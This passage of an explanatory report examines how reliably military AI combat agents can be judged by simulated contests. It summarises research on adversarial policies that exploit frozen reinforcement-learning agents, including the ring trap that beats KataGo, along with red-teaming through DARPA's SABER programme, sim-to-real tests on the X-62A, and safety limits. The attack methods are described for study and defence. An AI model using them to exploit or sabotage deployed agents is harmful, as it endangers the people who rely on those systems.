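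The champion is the easiest of the three to exploit, and even the defender in last place has a better worst case. An attacker who watched a few of the champion's matches would know where to land. The random defender can't be exploited, but it finished 28 points behind because it doesn't exploit predictable opponents, and a tournament with many of them rewards agents that do.

Nobody can calculate exploitability for a realistic combat simulation, because it depends on the agent's worst result against any possible opponent. Researchers can only estimate it by freezing the agent, treating it as part of the simulated world, and using reinforcement learning to train an opponent that is rewarded only for beating it. They call this opponent an adversarial policy and the frozen agent the victim. If the attacker wins 90 per cent of its games, the best possible opponent would win at least as many,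 so the attack sets a lower limit on exploitability. If the attack fails, the victim may be robust, or the researchers may have given up too soon.

### Opponents that win lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers to beat particular victims in games between simulated robots. The games were a penalty shoot-out, a contest between a runner and a blocker, and sumo wrestling between humanoids and between four-legged robots. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could play the victim without limit but had no access to the inside of its network.

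In the game with the runner, an ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time and the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of their games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by feeding it a fixed, normal-looking position for the blocker. The blinded runner did worse than before against the ordinary blocker but beat the adversarial one in 99 per cent of games, so the adversarial blocker's earlier wins had depended on what the runner saw.

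The method didn't always work. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker had to stay upright and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88 per cent of cases while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly against the four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more room to confuse a victim when it controls more of the numbers the victim sees, 24 for a humanoid opponent and 15 for a four-legged one. Four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, which could explain some of the difference. If the suggestion is right, an attacker has fairly little room to confuse an agent in a one-on-one dogfight, which sees the position, speed and orientation of a single enemy aircraft, but a lot of room to confuse an agent that faces a swarm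 of drones.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got a new blocker that won at least as often as the old one, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

### A trick that beat a superhuman Go program

The robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have come from mediocre play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network trained by self-play and searches through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

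The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal parameters. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

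The attacking program first learned to exploit passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this exploit completely.

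Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

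The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beat a program that beats professionals, so the results are non-transitive. A round robin with ordinary entrants would have ranked the attacker near the bottom, and few people would have considered it a threat to the champion.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A commander who relied on a combat agent's stated confidence could be misled in the same way. Players had also used KataGo for about three years without anyone reporting this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know, so long use against normal opponents is not much of a substitute for a deliberate attack.

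### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which an opponent was building the trap. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against one retrained version. Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training against the retrained programs, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 positions per move.

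In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this up with newer versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained an attacker against the current version of KataGo, then retrained KataGo until it stopped improving against that attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently, in case the old type caused the blind spot. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

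| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from trap positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, against the final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
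| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the top row used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the others used variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to avoid one often lost to the next.

The defences helped. Attackers generally needed more compute than before, and the 4 per cent result shows that an attack can work well at one search depth and almost fail at another. But attackers still needed less compute than the defenders. The attacker with the 81 per cent win rate used less than 5 per cent of the victim's training compute and had no exposure to the intermediate rounds. The final round's attacker used 26 per cent. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, while defending against an attacker that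 can respond takes a lot. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that meets only opponents that play as it does may never discover a mistake they all share.

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and later versions may hold up better. Attacking a combat agent could also be harder than attacking a Go program, because physical limits on an aircraft leave fewer bizarre moves to try. But it could be easier because mistakes can be decisive sooner. A Go player can sometimes win back lost stones over the next hundred moves, while a single second in the wrong place could end a fight in AlphaDogfight. Still, KataGo's very strong record against ordinary opponents did not protect it from opponents that studied it, so a strong record in a combat simulator can't be assumed to protect an agent either.

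### Whether an enemy would get to practise

Military developers can fairly object that the attackers in these studies could play against a frozen copy of the victim as often as they wanted, and no air force would give an enemy that kind of access to its combat agent.

Secrecy does help protect a champion. Wang and colleagues tested their attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which is high for a player that loses to amateurs but too low to rely on in a war. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better after learning the attacker's method from its game records. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

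An enemy could use the same method against a military agent, practising on a similar program and teaching its own pilots what worked. This would be easier if it stole the software or recovered a crashed drone. It would also learn from recordings, so publishing match logs would help an enemy as well as letting outsiders check a contest such as AI Fight Club. Organisers could reduce this risk by releasing logs only for contest versions and keeping the fielded version secret, but some risk would remain if both versions shared the same weaknesses.

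### Leagues, rematches and prizes

Organisers and game theorists can answer that the fault lies with narrow training and narrow contests, and that both can be widened.

The usual widening of training is a league, in which an agent faces many different opponents instead of copies of itself. Heron's league of 102 agents for Falco was one, and Wang and colleagues name several versions as possible remedies for KataGo's weakness. One of them, policy-space response oracles, works as follows:

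1. Play every agent in the league against every other and record the results.
2. Work out the equilibrium, the mixture of existing agents that no agent in the league can exploit.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add it to the league and return to step 1, until new agents stop finding anything to exploit.

In the example with two beaches, a defender that trained only against the latest attacker would keep switching between north and south as the attacker moved. The league keeps both attackers, arrives at the mixture of five in 12, and stops. This is quick with two beaches, but in a combat simulation the number of possible opponents is practically unlimited, and step 3 finds only those that the training algorithm happens to reach. The size of a league is therefore poor evidence of robustness, because 102 agents can share the same weakness. Better evidence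 would come from a new attacker trained after the league had finished, which is how Tseng and colleagues tested their nine-round program. Ideally, a separate team would train that attacker.

Another family of methods searches for the equilibrium directly. For each decision, counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts towards those with the highest totals. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players. It is hard to apply to very large games, but related techniques have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible courses of play than Go. These results make it plausible that designers can do better than plain self-play. But beating professionals doesn't show that a program is robust, because it can still have a weakness that people don't find, as KataGo did.

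Organisers could also hold repeated rounds, with time between them for the losers to study the champion. KataGo went through something like this between 2022 and 2024. Each time its developers repaired it, researchers built a new attacker, and the record shows roughly how much effort each side needed. A military contest run like this would show how quickly a champion's makers can fix a problem. But a champion that retrains between rounds is a new agent each time, and its earlier results no longer describe it. Gleave and colleagues point out that makers of safety-critical systems usually test a version and then freeze it. Freezing prevents retraining from introducing unexpected problems, but it also lets an enemy study a system that doesn't change.

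A prize for beating the champion would be the most direct test. The organiser would freeze the winner, let challengers play it as often as they like, and pay anyone who beats it reliably in fresh games by any legal means. A successful challenge would prove a specific weakness and set a lower limit on exploitability. If nobody succeeded, the strength of the evidence would depend on how hard the challengers had tried, so the organiser would have to publish how many games they played, how much compute they used and what they knew about the champion. Several of the attacks on Go programs used between 5 and 26 per cent of the victim's training compute. If 14 per cent were enough for Falco, which trained for about five weeks, an attacker with Heron's hardware would have needed about five days. That proportion comes from a board game and may not hold for air combat, but it suggests that such a challenge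 is practical.

The published format of AI Fight Club, a bracket with a championship title, has no stage in which opponents study the winner and try to beat it. Firms might also hesitate to enter if winning meant that outsiders would spend the next month looking for ways to make their product fail.

### People against one AI: the Marine Corps tournament

In Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament, people play against Strategy Robot's AI. The tournament is meant to train people, but it comes closer to letting opponents study an agent. Final standings won't be available until play ends, which is due to happen on 1 April 2027. Players use Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory began using it in January 2020 to test ideas about how Marines should organise and fight, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Wargaming with Command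 Professional Edition*.

According to the official announcement, which Harper quotes, the AI is "not a scripted computer opponent" and uses computational game theory to choose and adapt its plans during a game. Such methods can produce agents that are hard to exploit, but it would take testing, not an announcement written to attract players, to show whether this one is.

Several features would help a player find a weakness in the AI. Selected players can fight it many times if there are enough software licences, and the university prefers applicants who already know the software. MeriTalk reports that after each game they can also query a large language model about the game's data to find patterns in their own play. Four months of this by motivated officers is a more thorough test than the five fights in ten minutes that Banger had against Falco.

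However, the scoring rule counts only a player's five best games in each scenario, so it measures people's peak play. The average of those five games also rises with the number of attempts, even if the player learns nothing. Suppose a player's scores vary randomly on a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10.

| Games played in a scenario | Expected average of the five best scores |
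| --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 62 |
| 50 | 67 |

A high score may therefore mean that a player found a flaw in the AI, or only that the player had time for many games. The scoring rule can give the same result to a player who wins five games out of 50 and a player who wins 45 out of 50 using the same opening each time, but only the second has exposed a serious weakness. The difference matters little for awarding a prize but a great deal to anyone who wants to know how the AI would do at its worst.

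The university could learn about the AI's worst case with little extra work. It could ask the highest-scoring players to repeat their favourite plan in, say, 100 new games against an unchanged version of the AI, and publish the share they win. The games have to be new because the old ones were chosen because they went well. If Strategy Robot updated the AI halfway through the tournament, the university would also need to keep the two versions' results separate.

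Even then, poor results by the humans would be weak evidence that the AI is robust. Many people had played KataGo before a computer found the ring, and people could use it themselves once they knew about it.

### Enemies who ignore the rules

The discussion so far assumes that an opponent uses only the moves the simulation offers. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, each agent received exact data about its enemy fifty times a second. Opponents had no way to interrupt or falsify that data, which a real enemy would try to do.

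Jamming deprives an agent of information by blocking a radar or radio link when the agent needs it. Decoys mislead sensors that are still working. False data can enter through sensors, messages from other units or the agent's map. Attacks on the software may alter the agent or its training data, or steal a copy of the agent. The thief can then practise against the copy, as researchers did against KataGo, to look for ways to beat the agent within the rules.

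Organisers can turn some kinds of interference into legal moves. A coastal defence scenario could allow the attacker to jam one radar for ten minutes or launch 30 decoys, and teams would then train for both. That would make the contest more realistic, but it would cover only the interference organisers had thought of and knew how to simulate. Beyond that, exploitability has no clear meaning, because its formula takes the minimum over all possible opponents and nobody can list everything an enemy might do to a real sensor or computer.

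Testers therefore have to attack the complete system. The US programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to learn how. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) presents it as a way to build a red team that can serve as a model. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems as an enemy would. According to the article, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the AI, so the findings may not carry over to a battlefield. Military AI could be safer than the laboratory work suggests, because an enemy has less control, or less safe, because an enemy can combine several kinds of attack. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, describes the risks to AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

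Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, says that testers have concentrated too much on the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places where an enemy could interfere, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process of building the model. His 24-month plan begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, a similar set with drones, and a short period to write up the methods. The ground-vehicle exercises start by measuring how well the attackers and defenders do, which gives later exercises a baseline to improve on.

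DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will have to deal with several sensors on each vehicle, which is harder than fooling one camera. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system under test, to show how much difference that makes. The results could help settle the argument about secrecy by showing how much worse an attacker does without a copy of the software.

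DARPA accepted proposals for SABER until 6 May 2025. Its programme page lists no contractors, start date or results, so the programme's current stage is unclear. If it went ahead and runs for its full 24 months, it can't finish before May 2027.

Its results will also be a limited guide to combat agents. The ground vehicles use AI mainly to find their way over rough country, so a successful attack might stop a supply truck or send it into a ditch. That would show little about whether an enemy could lure an air combat agent into a bad manoeuvre or trick a coastal defence agent into firing its missiles at decoys. To find out, a red team would have to attack those agents while they were using the sensors and data links they would have in service.

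## Simulation and reality: what happened when agents left the simulator

An agent that no opponent can exploit inside a simulator may still fail outside it, because the simulator may not match the real world. The sim-to-real gap is the loss or other change in performance when an agent trained in simulation runs on real equipment. Most public evidence about this gap for combat agents comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used to continue its work after the AlphaDogfight Trials.

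### Fidelity and validation

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real thing. Validation means checking that it is close enough for a stated use. Validation depends on the use because an error that doesn't matter for one purpose can make the simulator unsuitable for another.

Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees and 820 feet per second (about 560 mph), then pulls out along a circular arc. It loses this much height:

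height lost = *v*²(1 − cos θ) / *a*

Here *v* is the speed, θ is the dive angle and *a* is the acceleration that bends the flight path. If the simulated aircraft can pull 230 feet per second squared, or about 7 G, it loses 856 feet of altitude. If the real aircraft manages 5 per cent less, it loses 901. The extra 45 feet don't matter for planning fuel stops, but an agent that has learned to hide from radar by levelling out 30 feet up will hit the ground.

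Adding detail to a simulator doesn't always make it better for testing agents. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, notes that cockpit layout and a sense of motion help people connect a simulator with reality but may be irrelevant to a machine. Pilots' impressions of a simulator may therefore be a poor guide to how well it tests agents.

### Where a combat simulator can go wrong

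Errors in a simulator's physics are the easiest to find. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a model of the X-62A that engineers built from flight tests. They fitted a simple linear model to the aircraft's behaviour in each of several flight conditions and stitched these models together. The result is probably most accurate near the speeds and altitudes that somebody has flown. Testers who doubt its accuracy at other speeds and altitudes can check it by flying the aircraft there.

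Sensors are harder to simulate. Search, a test pilot, lists some of their faults: warning receivers report threats that don't exist, radar readings of range and speed can be ambiguous, and infrared cameras lose aircraft that don't stand out against the sky. Without GPS, the error in an aircraft's estimate of its position may grow by 0.8 nautical miles every hour. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a small drone's path as measured by GPS and as estimated by the drone's camera-based system. The estimated path appears to pass through obstacles because the estimate was inaccurate.

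A simulator has to calculate weapons effects, meaning whether a shot hits and how much damage it does. AlphaDogfight simplified this by modeling the gun as a cone. Testers can check a better model by firing real weapons on a range, but each missile can be used only once, so they get few results.

The simulated enemy is the hardest part of a simulator to check. An enemy commander who learns what the other side expects can act differently, whereas measuring an aircraft's lift does not change it. Enemies also do not provide pilots for tests, and they have good reason to hide their best tactics and jamming until a war. Air forces can have their own pilots imitate the enemy, but the test then shows how well the agent does against the imitation. Even a simulator with perfect physics will favour the wrong agent if its simulated enemy attacks in a way that suits that agent.

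### Why training finds the errors

A pilot who finds a glitch in a simulator can recognise it and report it. A training algorithm can't distinguish a glitch from a clever tactic, because both raise the reward. What it sees is this:

simulated score = real performance + simulator error

Training searches for the highest simulated score, so it favours tactics that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 manoeuvres are equally good in reality, but the simulator's score for each one is off by a normally distributed random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. A tester who compares simulation with reality on randomly chosen manoeuvres will find no error on average. But the manoeuvre with the highest simulated score will look about 16 points better than it is. If the agent chooses from a million manoeuvres, the overestimate grows to about 24 points.

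A simulator can therefore pass a general check and still badly mispredict how an agent trained in it will perform. The useful check is to test the agent's chosen tactics in real flight.

### From the contest to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) put AI agents in control of the X-62A in early December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme saved at least a year by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had run AlphaDogfight flew the real aircraft, but the opponents and weapons were simulated.

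The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between DARPA's agents and its own. An official from the laboratory's programme said flying the agents was critical for checking how live flight differed from the simulator.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September 2023 the ACE team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but never had to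 during the dogfights.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while the Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* counts them up to September 2023, the month of the dogfights. The 100,000 changed lines can't all be counted as corrections of the simulator, because some may have added safety limits or new functions, and the officials did not break the figure down.

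Officials did not say who won the dogfight between an AI and a human pilot. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, says that the team had many test objectives and that asking who won doesn't necessarily capture the nuance. He said the purpose was to show that AI agents could be tested safely in air combat. Officials separately cited national security for withholding the win-loss ratio.

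Hefron's reason makes sense for a safety test, and the flights seem to have succeeded as one. But it leaves the public without the best measure of the gap between simulation and reality, which is the difference between an agent's win rates in the simulator and in the air from the same starting positions. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop. It is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulated fights. In May 2024 he rode in the aircraft as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

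### What differed in the air

DARPA's first account mentions "some differences" from the simulated results and no major problems, without giving details. Later accounts are more specific.

Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, which would damage a real aircraft. The team added such rules before the dogfights. An agent with no limit on how hard it can turn has a large advantage in a turning fight, so the AI might have won fewer of the simulated fights under the new rules.

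According to The Washington Times (2024), the agents also had to obey safety rules that Falco's training had left out. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a participant's account of the flights, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. These limits rule out much of what worked in AlphaDogfight. In the steady head-on pass from 3,000 feet to 500, an agent that had to turn away at 1,000 feet would do only 64 per cent of the damage of the full pass.

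Before its agents flew, Shield AI required them to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights they started with an advantage, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those they started on the defensive. Pilots on the early flights still found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately on later flights, but gives no figures. It also says that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one".

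The closing-speed problem shows why the type of error matters. The agent could fly the aircraft, so the simulator's physics was probably good enough for that purpose. The agent's training had given it no reason to approach in a way that allowed a stable shot. High scores in the simulator had not revealed this, but pilots noticed it within a few flights.

### From simulated targets to a live sensor

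In the early X-62A tests, the agent didn't have to find the enemy, which is one of the hardest parts of air combat. According to Search, it received all the data it needed from its adversary. The adversary's state might take fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas real sensors can deliver megabits of data every second, and someone has to decide how to convert that data into a form the agent can use. AlphaDogfight's agents had also received noise-free data.

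Accounts of the later dogfights differ slightly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a spokesman says that humans locked on to the targets while the AI flew the aircraft. Either way, the agent didn't have to find its opponent.

A later project, Have Remy, tested missile evasion. During 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train dozens of agents, then flew at least five of them on about six flights that autumn. There was no real missile. The agent responded to a simulated warning sent to the aircraft, although Defense One (2026) describes the onboard AI as having detected the missile.

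In April 2026 the Test Pilot School went further in a test series called Have Heat. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38, a crewed jet trainer, and an AI agent used the data to fly into position for an intercept. This is an important change because the agent had to work with live sensor data, which New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes as often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy.

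Lockheed Martin, which made both the sensor and the agent, reported the 27 intercepts in eight flights when it announced the tests in August. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the use of live infrared data but gives neither number. Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, so readers cannot calculate its success rate or assess the company's statement that it works "reliably." Neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler says whether the T-38 tried to escape or confuse the sensor.

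| Tests | Opponent or threat | How the agent got its information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated data |
| September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Supplied to the agent, which did not have to find the target |
| Autumn 2025 (Have Remy) | Simulated missile | Simulated warning |
| April 2026 (Have Heat) | Crewed T-38 | Live infrared sensor |

The tests replaced simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. This is sensible because a team that changes everything at once can't tell what caused a failure. It also means that no single flight series has tested a combat agent using its own sensors and real weapons against a real opponent trying to deceive it.

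### Combat beyond visual range

In most modern air combat, the pilots are too far apart to see each other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) attributes this to better weapons and sensors, and notes that the timing of radar use and missile shots becomes critical. Switching on a radar can reveal the aircraft carrying it. Firing a missile early gives the target more time to escape, but a pilot who waits may be shot at first. An agent has to make these decisions with incomplete information about the enemy's position and intentions.

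Much of the simulator's uncertainty about sensors, missiles and enemy behaviour therefore affects the fight at once. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents flew engagements beyond visual range in December 2022, but against a simulated adversary. DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to work with real sensors and several aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* lists the problems the programme is meant to address, including changing conditions, uncertain knowledge of both sides and deception, and calls them "previously avoided".

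AIR uses F-16s from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit called VENOM that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced an AI-controlled flight of one of these jets on 16 July. A pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back to land.

Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at the time, described the plan to Aerospace America. The agents begin with dogfights, then fight one against one at growing distances, then two against two, and finally four against four. A new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at this last stage. AI Fight Club's first event started with four-against-four fights, but in a simulator.

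Valpiani said the agents would have the same sensors and knowledge limits as human pilots. They would also use the same "weapons flyout models", which calculate where a missile would go, so the weapons remain simulated. He called the flights "kind of the final step in proving out the technology". He was more cautious in DARPA's release, saying that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether it could be trusted in the confusion of war.

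In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described the flights beyond visual range as the next step. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, confirms the planned move from single aircraft to several. DARPA had by then shown that an agent could fly a fleet F-16, but had published no results from live multi-aircraft combat.

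### Drone racing

Drone racing gives a clearer measure of transfer because the race takes place in the real world and anyone can time it. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained an agent called Swift largely in simulation, then raced it against three human champions on a physical course. The drone carried its own camera and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human.

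The first version of the simulator was not accurate enough. The team recorded real flights, measured how far the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added models of these differences to the simulator, and trained the agent further. The measurements made the simulator more accurate for the drone and course the team intended to use.

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are compatible with a true win rate of about 39 to 79 per cent, by the method used earlier for Falco's results. The races are therefore weak evidence that Swift was better than the champions, but strong evidence that its skill carried over from the simulator to real flight. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent and four from collisions with a gate. Swift had not learned to recover after a crash, and its vision depended on the surroundings looking much as they had in training.

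In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors. One knockout race can't show that autonomous drones are generally faster than people, but a win by a second laboratory makes it harder to dismiss Swift's success as a fluke.

It is doubtful how far the drone racing results apply to fighter aircraft. Search argues that differences in speed and manoeuvrability would probably invalidate conclusions about high-performance aircraft drawn from drone simulations. The task also differs from combat, because race organisers put the gates in known places, and the gates don't jam the camera or move when a drone approaches. Drone racing is good evidence that designers can deal with errors in simulated physics and sensors when they can measure them, but it provides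 almost no evidence about errors in the modelled enemy.

### Ways to narrow the gap

*VisFly* (2024), which presents a simulator for training drones, distinguishes two approaches. Designers can make the simulator more realistic, as Swift's team did, or they can train the agent on a wide range of slightly different simulated worlds. The latter is domain randomisation. It works like this:

1. The designers choose the quantities they are unsure about, such as weight, drag, sensor noise or the delay between a command and its effect.
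2. They choose a range for each.
3. Before each practice flight, the simulator draws new values from those ranges.
4. The agent trains for the best average reward over all the flights, so a tactic that works only for one exact set of values tends to lose out.

Wide ranges reduce performance. If the agent flying the diving aircraft in the earlier example trains with a pull that varies by up to 30 per cent either way, it has to prepare for the weakest pull and allow 1,223 feet to level out instead of 856. In an aircraft that performs exactly as designed, it will pull up far earlier than necessary, which an opponent may be able to exploit.

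*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports this trade-off from real flights. The researchers trained an agent to intercept a target with a small fixed-wing drone and a camera, varying the aircraft parameters by up to 30 per cent in training. The agent worked in the air, but they had deliberately made it very conservative, and they acknowledge that so much variation reduces performance and may not have been necessary. They stopped developing other versions once this one had worked in flight, so the experiment cannot show how much randomisation, if any, the agent needed.

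Designers can also increase the variation gradually. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), the agent flying a small drone trained with little noise and uncertainty at first, so that it could learn basic control, and with more as the tasks became harder.

The Have Remy project tried randomisation on a fighter. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the hope was that real conditions would fall within the variations used in training. The best agents moved up through three levels of simulator before they flew. Most of the time they rolled and pulled as expected, but one agent once banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, which made the crew float out of their seats.

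Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. The participants interviewed by Aerospace America agreed that the agents had managed the move to live flight, but stressed that the project did not aim to find out whether the AI could avoid every missile. The flights could show that the agents still flew much as they had in training, but not that their manoeuvres would defeat a real missile, because training and the live flights both used the same kind of simulated missile.

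Randomisation can only cover what the designers thought to vary, so testers also put limits around an agent that don't depend on its training. One method, the control barrier function, uses a quantity *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, it allows only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. If *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.2 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but at 100 feet it may descend at only 20.

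*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of such limits on the X-62A in September 2024. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests did not show how the system would handle an AI agent's commands. Limits like these reduce the harm from a sim-to-real gap but do not close it, because an agent that stays safely above the ground may still misjudge its opponent and lose.

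### How far to trust a simulator

The first argument for simulation is cost. Search reports that ACE required tens of millions of dollars and years of work, and that preparing for flight involved dozens of organisations. Have Heat produced three to four intercepts per flight. At that rate, a million intercepts would take about 300,000 flights, far more than any air force could pay for to train one agent. An agent also has to lose many fights before it learns to win, and nobody can afford to crash that many real aircraft.

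Critics can accept all this and still object to using the simulator to evaluate agents. If an agent wins 90 per cent of its simulated fights because the modelled enemy turns too late, running ten times as many fights will confirm the win rate but won't correct the error. The most important flaws are also likely to be ones nobody has thought of, since the designers would have fixed the others.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a simulator can be less accurate for training agents than for judging them. A training simulator can be quite wrong and still be useful if it produces agents worth testing in flight, since the flights will reveal the bad ones. Search calls trying to replicate sensor performance exactly "a losing strategy", because sensors and software change too quickly. He would rather have simple training environments that users can alter in days. This is a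 reasonable way to develop agents, but it makes separate evidence from flight more important.

The results of a simulated contest depend on the simulator's accuracy. Lockheed Martin's claim that AI Fight Club can evaluate teams as they would have performed in the real world therefore assumes that its Cogniverse simulator models four-against-four combat accurately. Its accounts of the first event include no comparison with flight data. The company is better placed than most to provide one, because it has access to the X-62A and says that it can recreate an agent's in-flight behaviour in a simulator. It could run the Have Heat intercepts in Cogniverse from the same starting positions, predict the results before looking at the flight recordings, and publish both. A close match would support using Cogniverse to evaluate intercepts of that kind, but the four-against-four fights would need a separate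 comparison.

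## Reliability: what many simulated wins can and cannot establish

Even in a simulator that matched reality perfectly, an agent could win most of its fights and still be unfit for use. Suppose it wins 900 of 1,000 fights but fires on friendly aircraft in ten. It may well go on to win most of those ten, so the win rate alone would not reveal the attacks.

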